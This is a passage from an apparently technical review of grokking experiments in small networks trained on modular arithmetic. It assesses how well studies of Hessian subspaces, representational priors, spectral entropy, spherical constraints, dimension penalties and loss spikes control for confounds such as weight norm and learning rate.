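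The comparison also rules out the size of the update as the reason for the failure. The dominant part makes up nearly the whole gradient, yet training stalls when updates use only that part and continues when they use only the small remainder. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same pattern when several machines train separately and periodically average their weights.

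The dominant part still has a function. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, trained small networks on 5,000 images using only the bulk part from the start. At a learning rate of 0.01, test accuracy was 37.6 to 39.6%, against 39.7% for SGD. At a rate of 0.1, removing 20 dominant directions lowered it to 19.9 to 32.5%, against 40.8% for SGD. Curvature kept growing in bulk-only training but levelled off under SGD. *BSFA* (2025) rescales the two parts separately and similarly finds that the dominant part mainly affects stability and the bulk part mainly affects speed.

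None of these studies involved grokking, and most of their evidence concerns training loss, which is already low during the grokking delay. That evidence may not carry over to test accuracy. Zakarin and Singh got the lowest training loss by giving more weight to the bulk, but the highest test accuracy by giving relatively more weight to the dominant part.

The Hessian's dominant subspace also differs from Xu's trajectory subspace. In the two-weight example, the weights travel along y and only oscillate along x. If the weights were saved every 100 steps, as Xu did, principal component analysis would pick out y, which belongs to the bulk. Keeping only the trajectory direction would then mean keeping only the bulk, and training would continue.

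*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) uses "bulk" in a different sense. It measures how the final weights respond to small changes in the initial ones, and the bulk is the set of directions in which those changes pass through training almost unaltered. Training confined to the bulk made no progress unless the bulk included about 4,000 directions, while training in the complement worked about as well as normal training. This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues, whose bulk is a different subspace.

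### Changing only the content of an intervention

Another kind of control keeps an intervention's form and strength fixed and changes only the information it carries. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 with an extra loss term. This term sorts the training examples into groups and rewards the network for making internal representations similar within a group and dissimilar across groups.

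Howe used three groupings. The true one puts pairs with the same a + b together, and the "sibling" one does so for a − b. The random one shuffles the true labels, which preserves the group sizes but leaves nothing to learn except the list itself. In a further control, Howe trained networks without the extra term but forced their weight norm to follow that of the true-grouping runs. Every run had a limit of 50,000 steps:

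| Training | Runs that grokked | Median grok step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 10 | 19,950 |
| True grouping | 22 of 30 | 24,400 to 33,325, depending on strength |
| Sibling grouping | 14 of 15 | 25,200 |
| Random grouping | 0 of 20 | none |
| Ordinary, with matched norm | 0 of 15 | none |

The true and random groupings gave different results, so not every extra loss of this form and strength has the same effect. This doesn't show that the true grouping helps, since fewer runs grokked with it than in ordinary training. At the highest strength, six of ten seeds grokked sooner with the extra term than without it, which is close to what chance would give, although the largest speedup was 2.75 times.

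The random grouping may have failed only because it is hard to learn. At the highest strength, models didn't fit even the training set until between steps 10,000 and 15,000. The sibling grouping is learnable, but it also suits the usual solution to addition, which places the numbers around circles and adds their angles. Subtraction uses the same circles with one angle reversed. Howe therefore cites a companion experiment that grouped examples by magnitude, a learnable pattern that circles can't express. Only 1 of 15 runs generalised, which suggests that the kind of structure matters, not just how hard it is to learn.

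### Matching the weight norm

The extra loss also raised the total weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150, and the norm can itself change the delay. So for each true-grouping run, Howe trained an ordinary run with the same seed and multiplied all its weights by a common factor at every step to match the true-grouping run's norm. None of the 15 matched runs grokked, so a larger norm cannot explain why some true-grouping runs grokked early.

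However, the match was incomplete because multiplying every weight also enlarges the output layer, whereas Howe attributes the growth under the extra loss mainly to earlier layers. The matched networks gave their predicted answers more than 99% probability, compared with 60 to 70% in the true-grouping runs. They may therefore have failed because their outputs were too large rather than because of their total norm.

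Howe also ran the opposite control, keeping the true grouping but holding the weight norm to that of the ordinary run with the same seed. All ten runs grokked, a median of 6.6 times sooner than ordinary training. Because these runs differed from ordinary training in the extra loss but not in the weight norm, they are the best evidence that the true grouping can speed up grokking. Howe doesn't report the same control with the sibling or random grouping, which would show whether the speed-up depends on the grouping being true.

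Fixing the norm at 45 gave a larger speed-up, 8.6-fold. But that run changed both the norm and the loss, and keeping the norm low can speed up grokking on its own.

Howe also blames the larger norm for "stalls", runs with the true grouping that did not grok within the limit. At the two higher strengths, 6 of 20 runs stalled. None of 40 runs stalled when Howe either held the norm to that of the ordinary run or gradually switched off the extra loss. Pooling the two methods gives p = 0.00077, but neither reached significance alone. All the conditions also reused the same seeds, so the 60 runs were not independent.

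The two remedies also test different explanations. Switching off the extra loss left the norm at about 120, close to the 121 in untreated runs, though it let the norm fall later. Those runs may have recovered because the extra loss stopped interfering. The runs with a controlled norm are more direct evidence that norm growth causes stalls.

Training with the true grouping stopped grokking entirely when Howe added Grokfast at its standard amplification. At a tenth of that strength, five of ten runs grokked, though Grokfast alone had shortened the delay on all five seeds tested. The filter also amplifies the gradient of the extra loss, which strengthens the grouping's influence. Filtering only the gradient of the original loss would show whether this causes the failure. The norm, which rose to 140 in the combined runs, may also be the cause.

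### Mixing representations

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, propose a different cause. They looked at the vectors a transformer computes just before its output layer and measured how evenly these vary across directions. If direction *k* accounts for a share p_k of the total variance and there are *d* directions, the spectral entropy is

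H = −(Σ p_k log p_k) / log d

H is 1 when the variance is split equally among four directions, 0.68 when the shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and 0 when all the variance lies in one direction. In ten runs on addition modulo 97, entropy fell during the delay before grokking.

To slow this fall, they mixed each example's vector with another's at every training step, 90% of the first with 10% of the second. Over ten seeds, grokking came an average of 5,020 steps later than the normal grok step of 14,360. The p-value of 0.044 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about twice that. In a second version, they kept the mixing but rescaled the weights to follow the normal run's norm. Of 30 runs, 28 grokked, on average 8,304 steps later than normal.

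The norm control shows that a change in the total weight norm doesn't fully explain the delay, though the norm may still matter. With mixing, grokking came more than 3,000 steps later when the norm was held to its normal course than when it was free to change, so the change in norm may have offset some of the harm from mixing.

Mixing may not change the entropy directly. If the two mixed examples are unrelated, mixing multiplies the variance in every direction by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the shares p_k and the entropy H stay the same. Any effect on entropy must then come from how the network learns in response to mixing.

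Mixing changes the task directly. Suppose the output layer gives each example's correct answer a score of 10 and every other answer 0. After mixing, the correct answer scores 9 and the other example's answer scores 1, so the gap shrinks from 10 to 8. This raises the loss and alters every gradient. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that altered gradients and changes in AdamW's averages could explain the delay. A useful control would disturb the outputs by the same amount without affecting the entropy.

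Their measurements are also evidence against a fixed entropy threshold. They report that in every run, H fell below 0.609 before the network generalised, but 0.609 is the average value of H at the grok step, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. At least one run was therefore above the threshold when it grokked. They also report that mixing stopped entropy from collapsing below the threshold, yet all ten mixed runs grokked. In an MLP, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but the network did not generalise within 80,000 steps.

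### Trying the same change on another task

If an intervention speeds up grokking only by making optimisation easier, it should help on other tasks too. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, used this reasoning to test a spherical constraint. The network scales the vector passed between its layers to length 1 at every stage, so only the vector's direction can carry information. The rows of the output layer also have length 1, so their dot products with the final vector are cosines. The network multiplies these by 10, which keeps every output between −10 and 10.

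On addition modulo 113, the constraint cut the mean grok step from 54,160 to about 2,480 at a learning rate of 0.0001, and from 7,800 to 820 at 0.0006. The constrained networks used no weight decay, while the ordinary ones used a decay of 1. But at the lower learning rate, adding the same decay to the constrained networks hardly changed the result, so the difference in decay does not explain the speed-up there.

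The control task was composing permutations of five objects (the group S₅), where the order of the two inputs matters. Eight of ten ordinary networks grokked, at step 39,900 on average. None of the constrained networks grokked within 100,000 steps, with or without decay, although they fitted the training set.

This shows that the constraint doesn't accelerate grokking on every task. Yildirim concludes that it suits the circular structure of modular addition but not the structure of S₅. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the learning rate also changed. Yildirim raised it to 0.001 for S₅ after every model had failed at the earlier rates, and reports no constrained addition runs at that rate. On S₅, the constrained networks may have needed a different learning rate from the ordinary ones.

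The geometric argument is also incomplete. Reordering the five entries of a vector never changes its length, so vectors of fixed length can represent permutations as well as additions. The constraint may still make such a solution hard to find, but that is a claim about training, not about what the sphere can represent. Several tasks that differ only in whether order matters would test Yildirim's explanation better than one harder task.

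Normalising the output layer alone did not remove the delay on addition. When Yildirim kept only the five strongest frequencies in the trained networks' output calculation, accuracy stayed above 99% in both ordinary and constrained networks. The faster networks had therefore found the same general kind of solution rather than a shortcut. However, every constrained network had both a fixed internal length and bounded outputs, so the experiments do not separate their effects. Bounded outputs limit naïve loss minimisation, which could explain much of the speed-up without involving circles.

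### Pushing the proposed cause in both directions

A proposed cause is more convincing if increasing it and decreasing it have opposite effects. In *How to Tame Grokking*, Kazanskii presents the number of dimensions a network uses for its internal representations as a control that works in both directions. This number, called the effective dimension, is (Σμ)²/Σμ², where the μ are the variances along the principal directions. It is 4 if four directions have equal variance and the rest have none.

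Kazanskii's method, GeomDR, adds a penalty equal to the total variance outside the *d* strongest directions, where the experimenter chooses *d*. The penalty starts after an initial period of normal training. On addition modulo 97, GeomDR cut an MLP's mean grok step from 362,100 to 6,900, a factor of 52. On a small transformer, it cut the mean from 66,400 to 33,000.

The 52-fold speedup is relative to a slow baseline with a weight decay of 0.1. Raising the decay to 1 without GeomDR lowered the mean to 27,200, though with a standard deviation of 43,900. GeomDR was about four times faster than that stronger baseline. This suggests that GeomDR does more than compensate for too little weight decay, but the spread is too wide to say how much more.

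GeomDR delayed or prevented grokking in other networks. With a target of four dimensions, its effect on transformers depended on their width:

| Width | Ordinary runs that grokked | GeomDR runs that grokked |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5, about twice as fast |
| 64 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 128 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

These results do not show two-way control of the proposed cause. GeomDR only penalises variance, so it pushed both the accelerated and the delayed runs towards fewer dimensions. If using fewer dimensions makes networks generalise earlier, the delays need another explanation. Four dimensions may be too few for the solutions that wider networks find. A two-way test would also increase the number of dimensions and check whether grokking came later.

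The MLP runs are a more direct test. Changing the target from 8 to 64 gave the networks clearly different effective dimensions, but Kazanskii notes that their accuracy curves stayed broadly similar. With ten seeds, targets of 16 and 64 both gave a mean grok step of about 7,000. So once the penalty was on, the effective dimension had little influence on timing in this range.

The order of events doesn't show whether the collapse in effective dimension causes grokking either. In ordinary runs, the effective dimension halved at about step 19,100, but grokking followed about 264,000 steps later. GeomDR shortened that gap to between 2,000 and 3,000 steps, so it must have changed something besides when the collapse happened.

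Smaller representations are one possible cause of GeomDR's benefit. Halving every representation cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing the effective dimension, so a network can lower the GeomDR penalty by shrinking its representations. Comparing GeomDR with a penalty on total variance, or on randomly chosen directions, would show whether compression into a few directions matters, but Kazanskii reports neither comparison. As in Howe's experiments, adding Grokfast removed the benefit, and none of the five combined runs grokked.

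### Reducing a proposed cause without the predicted delay

Sudden spikes in the training loss often accompany grokking, and some researchers have suspected that they help cause it. If so, damping the spikes should delay grokking. In *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability*, Itin tested this prediction in October 2026 on addition modulo 113, with a weight decay of 1.

Itin compared AdamW with four variants. One clips the gradient. VRAdam shortens its steps when the momentum is large, and so does a "cubic map", which Itin ran at two settings. At the stronger setting (k = 1), the cubic map cuts the step to a fifth when the momentum reaches 20 times its size early in training. The table gives the results for seeds 0, 1 and 2, with the largest loss measured from 1,000 steps after memorisation to the end of the run:

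| Method | Grok steps | Largest losses |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 20,400; 14,600; 14,500 | 0.71; 0.21; 0.57 |
| Clipping | 21,900; 14,200; 18,400 | 0.14; 0.04; 0.15 |
| VRAdam | 19,900; 12,700; 15,500 | 0.45; 0.05; 0.61 |
| Cubic map, k = 1 | 21,100; 11,400; 15,600 | 0.04; 0.23; 0.13 |
| Cubic map, k = 4 | 18,000; 12,600; 13,100 | 0.37; 0.02; 0.33 |

Clipping and the stronger cubic map lowered the median peak about fourfold, from 0.57 to 0.14 and 0.13. The median grok step rose from 14,600 to 18,400 with clipping and 15,600 with the cubic map. Both are within AdamW's range, and neither is a significant delay. Across all four variants, ten runs had a lower peak than AdamW on the same seed. Six of those runs grokked earlier than AdamW and four grokked later.

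The test rules out a strong dependence on the size of the spikes. If the grok step were inversely proportional to the peak loss, a fourfold reduction in peak loss would have moved the median grok step past the 50,000-step limit, but all the runs grokked well before it. Large spikes were also not sufficient for grokking, since no network grokked without weight decay, even though the peak loss reached 546 in one of those runs.

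A smaller effect remains possible. Three seeds per method are too few to rule out a delay of one or two thousand steps, and the methods that damp spikes also change the size of ordinary steps, which could speed up grokking enough to hide a delay. The measure is also flawed because it includes spikes that came after the network had generalised. When Itin counted only the earlier spikes, larger ones tended to accompany later grokking (rank correlation 0.50, p = 0.06), although a longer wait also leaves more time for a large spike to occur.

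The result also doesn't settle whether spikes matter in training without weight decay, where they seem most likely to. Liu and colleagues trained a network this way whose test accuracy rose with its spikes, but it needed 500,000 steps. Itin's runs without decay ended after a tenth as many.
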